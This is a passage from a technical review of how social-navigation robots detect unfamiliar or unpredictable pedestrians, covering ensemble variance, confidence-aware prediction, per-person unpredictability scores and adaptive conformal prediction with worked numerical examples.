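The exception is the test with dropped observations, which produced the second-highest variance. Both robots avoided collisions about equally well there, although the one that ignored variance took longer to reach its goal. Lütjens and colleagues interpret variance as a measure of how unfamiliar a situation is to the networks. On that interpretation, dropped observations are very unfamiliar but not especially dangerous, and a robot that treats variance as a measure of danger will sometimes be unnecessarily cautious.

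The averages also cover whole episodes, so they don't show how soon the variance rises after something goes wrong. A robot with half a second to assess a sprinting child needs the variance to rise within two or three observations.

All four tests imitate a faulty sensor. The pedestrian behaves exactly as in training, and only the robot's information about the pedestrian changes. The results are therefore evidence that the method can recognise unfamiliar data, but they do not show whether it can recognise an unfamiliar person.

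### Avoiding a region when the position is missing

A robot can keep away from a region only if it can locate it. The test that hid the pedestrian's position produced the highest variance of all, but it left the robot with no information about the direction of the danger.

The summed variance averaged 2.41, close to the maximum of 2.75 for eleven headings at 0.25 each. If the networks had fully agreed on two headings, the other nine could have added up to at most 2.25. This implies that in a typical time step the networks disagreed about at least ten of the eleven headings. In this test, the variance could signal a general danger but gave the robot little or no indication of which directions to avoid.

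An alarm of this kind does not steer the robot by itself, because if every heading has the same variance, the penalty is the same for all of them and the robot chooses by the mean and the travel time. Collisions fell anyway, so the variance must have differed between headings. Small differences would be enough, since a difference of 0.05 in variance outweighs five seconds of travel. The networks still received the pedestrian's velocity, and they may have agreed more about headings that had seldom led to a collision in training, though this is a guess. The robot could not have been steering away from the pedestrian, because it did not have the pedestrian's position.

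Of the four tests, the one with added noise gives the clearest evidence for regional avoidance. Lütjens and colleagues show one moment when the variance is higher for headings towards the pedestrian than for headings into free space, though it doesn't change smoothly from one side to the other. The robot turns away and passes safely, while the comparison robot collides after five time steps. In this test, the robot still had a rough position to avoid. When the position is missing altogether, slowing down looks like the better response, but a controller that chooses only among headings can't slow down.

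### The uncooperative pedestrian

Lütjens and colleagues introduce their method with a picture of an uncooperative pedestrian on a small personal vehicle, a kind of pedestrian missing from the training of a robot that has only been around cooperative ones. They tested a version of this case by training the robot among RVO pedestrians, who share the work of avoiding a collision, and then exposing it to pedestrians who did not. The robot's uncertainty did not rise significantly.

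This result appears in the discussion near the end of the paper, while the abstract describes a policy that cautiously avoids pedestrians who behave in ways it has not seen. The experiments don't support that description. They show caution when the data are corrupted, but the one test with unfamiliar behaviour gave no usable warning. The collision rates that Yao and colleagues measured show that a robot most needs a warning when it meets unfamiliar behaviour.

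Lütjens and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that an uncooperative pedestrian may not be new to the networks. An RVO pedestrian who is still far from the robot also walks in a straight line, so the training data already contains plenty of straight walking. People find someone who refuses to give way unusual because they expect others to give way, but the networks receive positions and velocities, which look ordinary until a considerate person would have begun to swerve. Even then the difference is small at first, about 11 centimetres in the previous section's example.

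If this is right, the low variance could be harmless or very dangerous. The networks may all have learned, correctly, that a person who walks straight at the robot from close by will hit it, in which case the mean term will make the robot turn. Or they may all have learned, wrongly, that people always move aside in the end. Suppose the five networks put the probability of a collision at 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5 and 6%, while the person is looking at a phone and will certainly not turn. The variance is 0.00005 and adds 0.01 to the cost, which is too little to make the robot take a detour of even a hundredth of a second.

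The other explanation is that dropout tends to understate uncertainty, as Kahn and colleagues had already warned. They also warned that a few bootstrapped networks, which are all a robot can usually run, often give an inaccurate estimate. On this view, the pedestrian really was unfamiliar, and a better measure of disagreement would have revealed it. Such a measure would solve the problem only if this second explanation is correct.

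### When all the networks agree and are wrong

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports both explanations, though most of it concerns image classifiers and other systems unrelated to pedestrians. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest support for the view that the pedestrian was not new to the networks. It argues that a network's uncertainty about its answer differs from the unfamiliarity of its input. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may classify an aeroplane with great confidence if the aeroplane shares whatever feature separates the two animals, because the training never required it to learn what else makes an aeroplane different.

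The same argument applies to ensembles, because with unlimited training data model uncertainty would vanish and the networks would agree about everything, including unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks that also estimated its own model uncertainty. As its training set grew, it became worse at recognising images that belonged to none of the three classes. They advise particular caution where training data are plentiful. A simulator can produce as much data as needed, so if a robot is trained on millions of encounters with polite pedestrians, its networks may also agree about rude ones.

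Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, take a more favourable view of ensembles. They separated the disagreement caused by training networks on different samples of the data from that caused by chance in training, such as the random starting values, and found that chance in training accounted for most of the disagreement. This helps explain why ensembles work well even when all the networks train on the same data. It also suggests that most of the disagreement in a system like that of Lütjens and colleagues would remain without bootstrapping.

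They prove that, with enough data, model uncertainty halves each time the amount of data doubles. The proof assumes that some setting of the network describes the true relationship between inputs and outcomes, and that this relationship holds in the training data. A pedestrian who ignores the robot breaks the second assumption, because the same position and velocity that led to a safe passage in training now lead to a collision. Training the networks from different starting values and on different samples of polite behaviour can't make them disagree about a change that none of their data contains.

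Other work supports the suspicion that the measure itself is too low. *Position* (2025) argues that current estimates of model uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, and that many methods underestimate it because they capture the randomness in training but miss the effect of which data set was drawn. Jain and Bates agree that an ordinary ensemble misses the effect of the data, but in their experiments it was smaller than the effect of randomness in training. Lütjens and colleagues did include the effect of the data by bootstrapping, so its omission can't be the main reason for their negative result.

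A more likely weakness is that Lütjens and colleagues measured the variance of the probabilities. Kahn and colleagues measured the variance of the raw output f, before the logistic function, because that function is almost flat for large negative values. Networks can therefore differ widely in f and still produce nearly the same probability. Suppose five networks output −12, −10, −8, −6 and −4 for a heading. The probabilities run from almost zero to 1.8%, with a variance of about 0.00005. This again adds only 0.01 to the cost used by Lütjens and colleagues, so their robot would have missed any disagreement of this kind. With λ = 2, the pessimistic formula of Kahn and colleagues would raise the estimate from 0.03% to about 9%.

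Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, found a similar effect in image classifiers. Disagreement in the raw outputs (logits) often separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones much better than a standard measure of model uncertainty based on the final probabilities, and it never did worse. It performed about as well as a simpler measure that doesn't separate model uncertainty from noise. Measuring disagreement in the raw outputs would be a small change for a robot, but it shouldn't be expected to reveal a pedestrian when the networks' raw outputs also agree.

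The choice of network also affects how much uncertainty rises under a distribution shift. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) took networks that detect objects in photographs and tested them on other kinds of image, including tattoos. On the tattoos, Faster R-CNN's accuracy score fell by about 76% and its uncertainty nearly doubled, from 0.796 to 1.569. RT-DETRx's score fell by about 69%, but its uncertainty hardly changed. A robot using RT-DETRx would get very little warning that its detector was failing.

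No single technique works best everywhere. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) compared techniques on three tabular datasets. When the data shifted away from the training data, model uncertainty was highest with an ordinary ensemble on one dataset, with dropout on another, and on the third with BatchEnsemble, a kind of ensemble that uses fewer resources because its members share most of their weights. In *Disentangling Uncertainty for Safe Social Navigation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Flögel, Gómez Villafañe and colleagues found dropout more sensitive than an ensemble, though neither reacted much to people who walked faster.

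### Comparing the forecast with what happens

The closest recent parallel to the experiments of Lütjens and colleagues is a test on a simulated spacecraft in *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). They trained a policy to land the spacecraft, then introduced nine kinds of fault and compared how well eight detectors detected them. Each detector's score is how often it rated a faulty moment as more suspicious than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ensemble disagreement averaged 0.720 and came fourth.

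That score would mean many false alarms. To catch 95% of the faulty moments, the ensemble would also have to flag 64% of the normal ones. It was also slow to raise an alarm, taking an average of 132 time steps out of a possible 334 with the threshold that Mittag and colleagues set from normal flights. This average counts each missed fault as 334 steps.

The detectors found some faults easy and others hard, in the same pattern as in the pedestrian experiments. When Mittag and colleagues added noise to the observations, set some of them to zero or shuffled them, the best detector scored at least 0.998. The hardest fault changed how the spacecraft moved, but only when the policy fired the main engine, and no detector scored above 0.636 on it. An uncooperative pedestrian is a similar problem, since the only unusual thing about such a person may be how they respond to the robot. The evidence is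 limited to one policy on one simulated task, with 20 test flights for each fault.

The detector with the best average, 0.874, also used an ensemble but ignored how much the networks disagreed. It compared their forecasts of the next moment with what then happened, and raised its score when even the closest forecast was wrong. It can therefore work even when all the networks make the same mistake. It was also the best detector for the engine fault, though 0.636 is a poor result. It was the slowest of the eight to raise an alarm, because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score it had given in normal flight.

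A robot on a pavement can do the equivalent by forecasting that the person ahead will begin to move aside, then checking whether they do. Because each error is tied to a person rather than a heading, the robot can keep a separate score for everyone it is tracking. But it has to wait for the forecast to fail, which uses up some of the 0.8 seconds or less it has to notice that someone isn't going to swerve.

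## Scoring how unpredictable each person is

When a robot scores people by comparing their movement with a forecast, the meaning of the score depends on the model that made the forecast. For example, someone who walks straight at the robot without swerving fits a model in which people head directly for a goal, but not one in which people give way.

### Confidence in a model of walking

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, developed a score for a small drone that shares a room with one walking person. The drone has a list of places the person may be heading for, and its model expects the person to take the shortest route. For each possible next step, it calculates how much extra distance the step would add to the trip. The probability of a step is proportional to

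e^(−β × extra distance),

where β is the drone's confidence in its model. When β is high, nearly all the probability goes to the direct route. When β is zero, every step is equally likely.

Earlier work called β the rationality coefficient and treated it as a property of the person, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as a property of the model. For example, someone who walks round a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but a drone whose model doesn't include the spill will forecast the wrong path.

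The drone has to estimate β from what it sees. It keeps a probability, or belief, for each of about ten candidate values and updates them after every step with Bayes' rule:

new belief in β = (probability of the observed step under β × old belief in β) / (sum of the same product over all candidates).

Suppose there are only two candidates, 10 and 0.05. The person's goal is far away, and every quarter second they move 25 centimetres in one of four directions.

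| Step | Extra distance | Probability if β = 10 | Probability if β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 0 | 85% | 25% |
| Left | 0.25 m | 7% | 25% |
| Right | 0.25 m | 7% | 25% |
| Away from the goal | 0.5 m | 0.6% | 25% |

If the drone starts with a 50% belief in each candidate, the person's first step towards the goal raises its belief in β = 10 to 77%, and a second raises it to 92%. A first step to the left would have lowered it to 22%.

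A long record of normal walking can delay the response. After ten direct steps, the belief in β = 10 is about 190,000 times the belief in β = 0.05, and it takes ten sideways steps to reverse that. Those steps last 2.5 seconds, which is all the time a delivery robot has to judge an approaching walker. Fisac and colleagues reduce the delay by moving the beliefs slightly back towards equality after each observation, so that older steps count for less.

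### How low confidence spreads the forecast

The drone forecasts the person's position by applying the step probabilities repeatedly, weighted by the probability it assigns to each value of β. In the same example, if the drone assigns all the probability to a β of 10, the forecast gives a 53% chance that the person will be exactly 1 metre closer to the goal after four steps. If it assigns it all to a β of 0.05, that chance falls to 0.4%, and the forecast becomes a roughly round patch centred on the person's current position.

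The planner rejects any point on a path where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. A confident forecast therefore blocks a narrow strip in front of the person, while an uncertain one blocks a wider area on all sides. The planner estimates the collision probability for the whole path as the highest probability at any single moment. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to correct it.

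A low-confidence forecast can still miss somebody who has chosen a new direction. In the simplified example, the chance of four steps to the left is also 0.4%, below the 1% limit, so the drone could plan to be 1 metre to the person's left in one second, exactly where someone who has turned left and keeps walking will be. This happens because the model treats each step as independent, so at low confidence it describes a person who wanders about and covers ground slowly.

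For their main tests, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared a drone that estimated β with two that fixed it at 0.05 and 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When people walked round a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the drone that estimated β almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than the other two, which both came closer to the person. A low β produces a forecast of wandering, which may partly explain why fixing it at 0.05 was no safer. When people headed for a goal missing from the drone's list, the distances were similar, but the drone that estimated β was several seconds faster.

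The recorded walkers could not react to the drone, and a motion-capture system had measured their positions about 235 times a second, far more often than the laser on a delivery robot could. Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues developed the method further in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (2020) and demonstrated it on a real drone flying near a pedestrian.

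This model includes no assumption that people will give way. A pedestrian who ignores the robot and walks directly to a known goal therefore fits the model well, so confidence stays high and the robot plans around the pedestrian's predicted path. The ensemble of Lütjens and colleagues gave no useful warning about such a person, but with this model the robot doesn't need one.

The method can also score a learned predictor. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies it to Trajectron++, a network that forecasts the movements of road users. In one driving scene, a car pulls past a stop sign while the cars around it stay still. The network takes account of the neighbouring cars and expects this one to stay still too. An approaching vehicle travelling at 21 metres per second lowers its confidence score for that forecast as soon as the car moves, and detects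 a possible collision 47.8 metres before the stop line. Without the confidence score, it detects the danger about 2 seconds later, at 5.83 metres, and crashes despite braking as hard as it can.

### Forecasts that fill the room

*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) extended confidence-aware prediction to several people. The robot simulates 8,192 possible futures for each person, giving each future its own goal and value of β according to the robot's current beliefs. A graphics processor runs these simulations in parallel and can update the forecast for one person about 125 times a second. With five people and more possible goals, the rate fell to 11 times a second, still faster than the robot replanned its path.

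In a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, these forecasts covered most of the free floor, and the robot became too cautious. Lu and colleagues fixed this by excluding fast movements from the forecast of anyone the camera detected standing still. This frees a lot of space, but the forecast no longer covers a person who suddenly starts moving fast. The trials also included an unreported number of near-misses, which Lu and colleagues attribute to tracking errors and to differences between real people and the model.

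### Switching to a slower policy

In *Intent-Aware Pedestrian Prediction for Adaptive Crowd Navigation*, Katyal, Hager and Huang (2020) used forecast errors to switch a simulated robot between two policies, a fast one with a preferred speed of 2.0 metres per second and a slow one limited to 1.0. The robot normally used the fast policy. It switched to the slow one when the distance between a pedestrian's forecast and true final positions was more than three standard deviations above the training average.

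The robot can measure this error only after the forecast period ends. In separate tests on recorded pedestrians, Katyal and colleagues forecast 4.8 seconds ahead, longer than the fast robot's average trip of about 4.6 seconds. The switch could have helped in the navigation tests only if they used shorter forecasts.

The training crowd consisted of ORCA pedestrians with fixed settings. For the test, Katyal and colleagues varied the pedestrians' preferred speed from 0.5 to 2.0 metres per second, along with their size and how far ahead they looked for collisions. The robot made 500 trips among five of these pedestrians with no novelty detector, and another 500 with each of three detectors:

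| Novelty detector | Collisions | Average trip |
|---|---|---|
| None (always fast) | 70 | 4.62 s |
| One-class SVM, a conventional detector | 68 | 5.34 s |
| Errors of Social GAN, an older predictor | 45 | 6.31 s |
| Errors of Katyal and colleagues' predictor | 40 | 6.74 s |

Collisions fell by 43%, from 70 to 40. But trips were also longer in every row with fewer collisions, and the comparison doesn't include a robot that always uses the slow policy, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from noticing novel movement and how much from driving slowly.

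A threshold on single errors can also miss a person whose forecasts are always slightly wrong. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) accumulates the errors instead, with a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum). After each observation, the score changes by

log(probability of the error in unfamiliar traffic / probability of the error in familiar traffic).

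In the standard version, the score can't fall below zero, so earlier normal behaviour can't offset later errors as it did in the drone example. One test in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* raised the alarm at a score of 7. If each error were four times as likely in unfamiliar traffic as in familiar traffic, the score would rise by 1.39 with each observation and pass 7 at the sixth, after about 1.5 seconds at four observations a second. The three versions of the method took 3, 5 and 8 observations to detect a change.

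Those calculations require an estimate of what normal errors look like. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that normal errors switch between a low and a high level as traffic changes, and adjusts the alarm threshold to match. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) also removes the need to describe unfamiliar errors in advance. All this work concerns driverless cars, but a pavement robot could run the same calculation for each track.

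Switching policies also slow the robot down around everyone nearby when only one person is unusual, and better detection would not solve this. Suppose 5% of pedestrians trigger the switch. The chance that at least one person nearby triggers it is 40% with 10 people and 64% with 20. In the tests of Katyal and colleagues with ten pedestrians, collisions fell from 99 to 54, but the average trip grew from 5.21 to 8.49 seconds. If the robot covered the same distance and always moved at either 2 or 1 metres per second, it must have spent about three-quarters of the longer trip at the slower speed. All the pedestrians in that test had unfamiliar settings, so much of this caution may have been reasonable, but it would be harder to justify around one unusual person and nine ordinary ones.

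### Training with a known amount of randomness

In *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation*, Pohland, Tan and colleagues (2024) make the same objection to switching policies. They designed a robot that is more cautious only around people who seem unpredictable. They started with SARL, one of the older policies that hit people standing still in Van Der Meer and colleagues' tests, and changed its training, inputs and reward.

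For training, they gave each ORCA pedestrian a deviation ρ between 0 and a chosen maximum. At every step, the pedestrian moves with

velocity = (1 − ρ) × ORCA velocity + ρ × random velocity.

The random velocity comes from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, whose variance in each direction equals the pedestrian's preferred speed. If a pedestrian's preferred speed is 1 metre per second and their ORCA velocity is 1 metre per second straight ahead, then with ρ = 0.1 their forward speed averages 0.9 metres per second and usually stays within about 0.1 of that. With ρ = 0.5, it averages 0.5 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the pedestrian moves backwards in about one step out of six. These movements can look irrational and cause collisions, as Pohland and colleagues intended.

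A robot that meets such a crowd at the start of training has trouble learning anything, because the random movement hides the regular pattern of ORCA. Pohland and colleagues therefore began with ordinary ORCA pedestrians and raised the maximum ρ by 0.1 after every 2,000 episodes. Training ended after 12,000 episodes, with the maximum ρ at 0.5.

### Estimating a score for each person

The robot cannot observe ρ, so a separate network estimates it from each person's recent speed and acceleration. The network can use up to 20 time steps of 0.25 seconds, or 5 seconds of movement. With all 20 steps, the estimates had a standard deviation of about 0.1, and they were less accurate with fewer steps. A walker first detected 8 metres away reaches a moving delivery robot in about 3.5 seconds, so the robot would have to act on a less accurate estimate.

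The rest of the policy is a value network, which estimates the robot's future reward from a given situation. Pohland and colleagues trained it with the true values of ρ and switched to the estimates only after training. They kept the two networks separate so that the value network would learn to use a measure of deviation, which they hoped would also work for people who don't move like noisy ORCA pedestrians.

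In one plotted example, the network gave high scores to simulated people who walked straight through the middle of a crowd without avoiding anyone. This is encouraging, because earlier methods struggled with uncooperative pedestrians. But the network receives only speed and acceleration, so its inputs are the same for a person walking steadily through a crowd and one walking at the same steady pace across an empty square. It may therefore give a high score to somebody who had no reason to swerve.

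### Turning the score into a distance

The original reward penalised the robot for coming within 0.1 metres of anyone. Pohland and colleagues replaced this constant with a discomfort distance for each person,

d = ρ + 0.2 metres.

The robot is meant to stay 0.3 metres from a nearly regular pedestrian (ρ = 0.1) and 0.7 metres from a very irregular one (ρ = 0.5). If it comes closer, the penalty at each step is 0.125 times the shortfall.

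If the robot passes 25 centimetres from each of these people for one second, or four steps, the penalty is 4 × 0.125 × 0.05 = 0.025 for the regular person and 4 × 0.125 × 0.45 = 0.225 for the irregular one. The penalty for a collision is 0.25. Passing close to the irregular person is therefore penalized almost as heavily as hitting someone, which gives the robot a reason to treat the two people differently.

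Pohland and colleagues ran 500 trials among noisy ORCA pedestrians with several settings, and the adjustable distance worked better than a fixed distance for everyone at every level of maximum ρ. With a fixed distance of zero, the robot often hit people, and with more than 0.1 metres it often ran out of time. A fixed 0.1 metres worked well when the maximum ρ was 0.3 or less, but not in more irregular crowds.

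### Which change reduced the collisions

Real people don't move with Gaussian noise, so Pohland and colleagues also tested the robot in 100 scenarios with up to 20 people who moved more realistically. Each person followed ordinary ORCA, the learned policy CADRL or a straight line, with randomly chosen settings. Training had not included CADRL or straight-line walkers. The researchers added the three changes to SARL one at a time. The last column gives travel time in the hardest 10% of scenarios, as a multiple of the fastest possible time.

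| Policy | Scenarios with a collision | Total collisions | Time spent in people's personal space | Travel time, hardest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SARL | 26% | 153 | 17.0% | 1.92 |
| Changed training | 13% | 39 | 13.5% | 2.11 |
| Changed training and score | 20% | 84 | 13.1% | 2.04 |
| Changed training, score and reward | 11% | 28 | 10.8% | 1.77 |

The full method reduced collisions by 82%. This figure counts every collision in a scenario, and the original policy averaged nearly six in each scenario where it hit anyone. The share of scenarios with at least one collision is a better guide to how often a trip goes wrong, and it fell by 58%, from 26% to 11%.

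Most of that reduction came from training among irregular pedestrians, which alone brought the figure down to 13%. The remaining difference of two scenarios in 100 could easily be chance. The score and the new reward helped more clearly on the other measures. The robot trained only among irregular people became cautious around everybody and was slower than the original in hard scenarios. The full method was faster than both and spent less time in people's personal space.

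Adding the score without changing the reward more than doubled the collisions, from 39 to 84. Pohland and colleagues suggest that the value network learned patterns that hold only for noisy ORCA pedestrians. One such pattern comes from the formula, which makes a person with ρ = 0.5 move forward at only half the ORCA velocity on average in training. The network could therefore learn that it is often safe to cross in front of people with high scores. Someone who walks in a straight line through a crowd may get the same score but doesn't slow down. The old reward didn't discourage this mistake, because it required the same distance from everyone. The new reward penalizes a close pass more when the person's score is high, whatever movement produced the score.

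### The TurtleBot trial

Pohland and colleagues then ran the full method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled research robot with one forward-facing camera that records colour and depth. A standard network, YOLOv3, detected people in the images. The robot met people in three familiar situations (crossing its path, passing it and being overtaken) and two unfamiliar ones (standing still and stopping). The last two were unfamiliar because the ORCA pedestrians in training kept moving.

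The robot behaved much like the original SARL around people who kept moving. It identified those who stood or stopped as unpredictable and kept further away from them than SARL did. The trial shows that this behaviour carries over to a real robot, but Pohland and colleagues report no distances or collision rates for it, so we can't tell how reliably.

They left out zigzagging and other erratic movement because the robot processed images slowly and had a narrow field of view. When someone left the camera's view, the software briefly assumed that the person kept moving at the last measured velocity. That assumption works poorly for someone who changes direction every second, so the hardest cases for the tracker remain untested on hardware.

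### Steady runners and tight spaces

The score measures how far someone departs from the crowd in training, not how hard that person is to predict. The TurtleBot therefore treated people standing still as unpredictable, although they are easy to forecast. The same problem arises with a jogger running in a straight line at a steady 3 metres per second. The jogger's speed may be unlike anything in training, but a forecast that continues the current velocity would be accurate.

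Fisac and colleagues separate speed from confidence. Their drone uses a running average of the person's speed in its forecast, so someone who runs directly to a known goal can still fit the model. The score network of Pohland and colleagues takes speed as an input, and they report no test with runners. If it gives a jogger a high score, the robot leaves extra room around someone quite predictable, while a low score may leave only 0.2 or 0.3 metres, which the jogger covers in a tenth of a second. A jogger covers even 0.7 metres in 0.23 seconds, less than one decision step. A safer design would use measured speed to decide how early to move and use the score only for departures from the forecast based on that speed.

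Two recent tests with hurried pedestrians don't settle the matter, because everyone in them moved more slowly than an average jogger. *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026) tested a robot that follows a person through a crowd in which 15% of people walked at 1.4 to 1.7 metres per second. The robot's policy was most likely to fail in dense, fast crowds and when people turned suddenly. Yao and colleagues let 20% of people move at up to 2.0 metres per second. Their method sizes safety zones from measured forecast errors, and its success rate fell by 9 to 10 percentage points, compared with 13 to 19 for the alternatives.

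A narrow passage may not have room for the extra distance. If a robot 0.4 metres wide meets a person 0.6 metres wide in a passage of 1.5 metres, the gap between them can be at most 0.5 metres. That is enough for a person with ρ = 0.1 but not for one with ρ = 0.5. The robot can squeeze past and accept the penalty, or wait and risk getting stuck. Pohland and colleagues name tight spaces as a limitation and suggest that the robot could also change its speed near unpredictable people.

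### Scoring cooperation

Some methods estimate only whether each person is making way for the robot. Martinez-Baselga, Sebastián and colleagues (2024), in *AVOCADO*, replace the equal sharing of ORCA with a cooperation score α for each person. If the robot and the person together must change their relative velocity by u to avoid a collision, the robot makes

(1 − α) × u

of the change. ORCA corresponds to α = 0.5. Suppose the required change is 0.4 metres per second. The robot contributes 0.2 if it expects equal sharing, but all 0.4 if α = 0, which means that the person ignores it.

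The robot updates α from measured positions and velocities, using a formula adapted from models of how people form opinions. The formula needs no training data, so it doesn't rely on new pedestrians behaving like those in a training set. The robot does have to observe some movement first. Underestimating α only makes it swerve further than necessary, but if it overestimates α, the two changes together may not prevent the collision.

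In *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a network to label each person as cooperative or uncooperative based on their recent movement. The robot keeps a larger safety margin around uncooperative people and also varies how far ahead it plans. The simulator supplies the correct labels for training, because it determines which pedestrians react to the robot.

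Shi and colleagues tested the system on three simulated crowds of 20 people, with 250 cases for each. When half the people cooperated, it collided in 2.8% of cases, compared with 5.6% for GST-RL, an older learned policy that forecasts pedestrians' paths. When nobody cooperated, which is where the labels should matter most, it collided in 11.6%, compared with 10.0% for GST-RL. In that crowd it was also within the safety distance of someone in 25.8% of time steps, about twice as often as GST-RL, although its trips were shorter. They leave further ablation results for a later version, so the separate effect of the labels is still unknown.

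## Widening safety zones when forecasts go wrong

Pohland and colleagues used a fixed formula to turn each person's score into a distance. A robot can instead measure how far off its recent forecasts were and leave that much room. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for doing this, surrounds each forecast position with a prediction region that should contain the person's true position with a chosen frequency. Coverage is the share of cases in which it does.

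### A radius from past errors

Suppose a robot has made 19 forecasts of pedestrians' next positions and recorded how far off each one was. It uses the 18th smallest error as the radius of a circle around its next forecast. If the new error arises in the same way as the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all 20 errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The circle contains the person if the new error takes one of the first 18 places, which has a 90% chance of happening.

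With n past errors and an acceptable miss rate α, the radius is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest error. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) prove the result in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*. It holds for any trajectory predictor, and a poor one produces larger circles. But it requires the errors to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If a calm crowd starts running, the later errors are larger than the earlier ones and the condition fails.

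The 90% coverage is also an average over all pedestrians. If one pedestrian in 20 is atypical and the circle misses every atypical pedestrian, coverage can still be 90% if the circle contains about 95% of the others.

### Adjusting the radius after every step

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, removed the need for exchangeability by correcting the region as new observations arrive. Their method changes the rank of the past error that serves as the radius. After a run of misses it can ask for a rank beyond the largest error, and the region becomes infinite. A simpler version changes the radius itself, and Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, call it quantile tracking:

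new radius = old radius + γ × (miss − α).

Here miss is 1 if the person was outside the region and 0 if they were inside, and γ is the learning rate. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.1, each miss adds 0.09 metres and each forecast without a miss removes 0.01 metres. These changes balance when one forecast in ten is a miss, which is 90% coverage.

This balance is the reason for the method's guarantee. Once the radius exceeds every possible error there are no more misses, so it can't keep growing, and the number of misses must stay close to α times the number of steps. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that over T steps the miss rate differs from α by at most

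(b + γ) / (γT),

where b is the largest possible error. The proof assumes nothing about how people move, so it holds even for someone who is trying to defeat the robot's forecasts.

But the guarantee applies only in the long run. If errors can reach 2 metres and γ is 0.1, the limit is 21/T. The limit takes 2,100 steps to fall to one percentage point, or almost nine minutes at four steps a second. A walker who first appears 8 metres away reaches a delivery robot within about 14 steps. Over 14 steps, the formula allows a difference of 150 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing.

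The guarantee also does not apply to the next step. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that regions would have to be infinite to ensure coverage at a particular step without any assumptions, and a robot that had to avoid infinite regions could not move. Even regions that achieve long-run coverage can be useless. For example, a rule that repeatedly produced nine enormous circles followed by one of zero size would reach 90% coverage.

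Coverage also doesn't guarantee safety, because a region that contains the person prevents a collision only if the robot stays out of it. A person who ends up outside the region isn't necessarily in danger, since they may be walking away from the robot.

### The lag behind a runner

Suppose someone has walked so steadily that their radius has shrunk to 0.05 metres. They then start running at 4 metres per second, and the radius has to reach 0.5 metres to cover the new errors. With a learning rate of 0.1, each miss adds 0.09 metres, so this takes five misses. At 0.25 seconds per step, that is 1.25 seconds, in which the runner covers 5 metres.

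| Learning rate | Added per miss | Misses needed | Time | Distance run | Time to shrink from 0.5 m to 0.05 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 m | 10 | 2.5 s | 10 m | 22.5 s |
| 0.1 | 0.09 m | 5 | 1.25 s | 5 m | 11.25 s |
| 0.2 | 0.18 m | 3 | 0.75 s | 3 m | 5.75 s |

If the runner starts 8 metres away and heads for a delivery robot moving at 1 metre per second, the robot must begin to stop when the gap is still 5.2 metres. By the time the radius is large enough, the gap has shrunk to 1.75 metres with a learning rate of 0.1, or 4.25 metres with a rate of 0.2, and both are too late. The radius grows with every miss, so the robot can start to react earlier, but the zone would still be too small.

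The lag matters less with a predictor that extends the person's current velocity, because its forecasts become accurate again once the tracker has measured the new speed. It is worst when a person's movement keeps changing, or when a predictor trained only on walkers keeps forecasting walking motion.

A robot can't score a forecast for 1.25 seconds ahead until 1.25 seconds have passed. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that scores each forecast when its target time arrives and uses the result for the next forecast of the same length. The paper tests the method on a drone that avoids a flying frisbee. The method's coverage guarantee applies only to forecasts one step ahead.

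A higher learning rate shortens the lag but makes the zone less stable. At a rate of 0.2, one unlucky miss widens the zone around an ordinary walker by 18 centimetres, and the robot may swerve for no reason. Gibbs and Candès describe this as a trade-off between adaptability and stability. The best rate depends on how fast conditions are changing, which nobody knows in advance.

### Running several learning rates at once

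Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, avoid having to choose a single learning rate. Their method, dynamically-tuned adaptive conformal inference (DtACI), runs several copies of the update side by side, each with its own learning rate, and gives the most weight to whichever has done best recently.

At each step, every copy receives a loss. With α = 0.1, the loss is 0.9 times the shortfall if the error exceeded the copy's radius, and 0.1 times the excess if the radius was larger than necessary. The method multiplies each copy's weight by

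e^(−η × loss),

where η sets how quickly the weights change, and then gives every copy a small equal share. This share keeps the fast copy available during long calm periods, so that it can take over when behaviour changes. The method picks a copy at random according to the weights or uses their weighted average.

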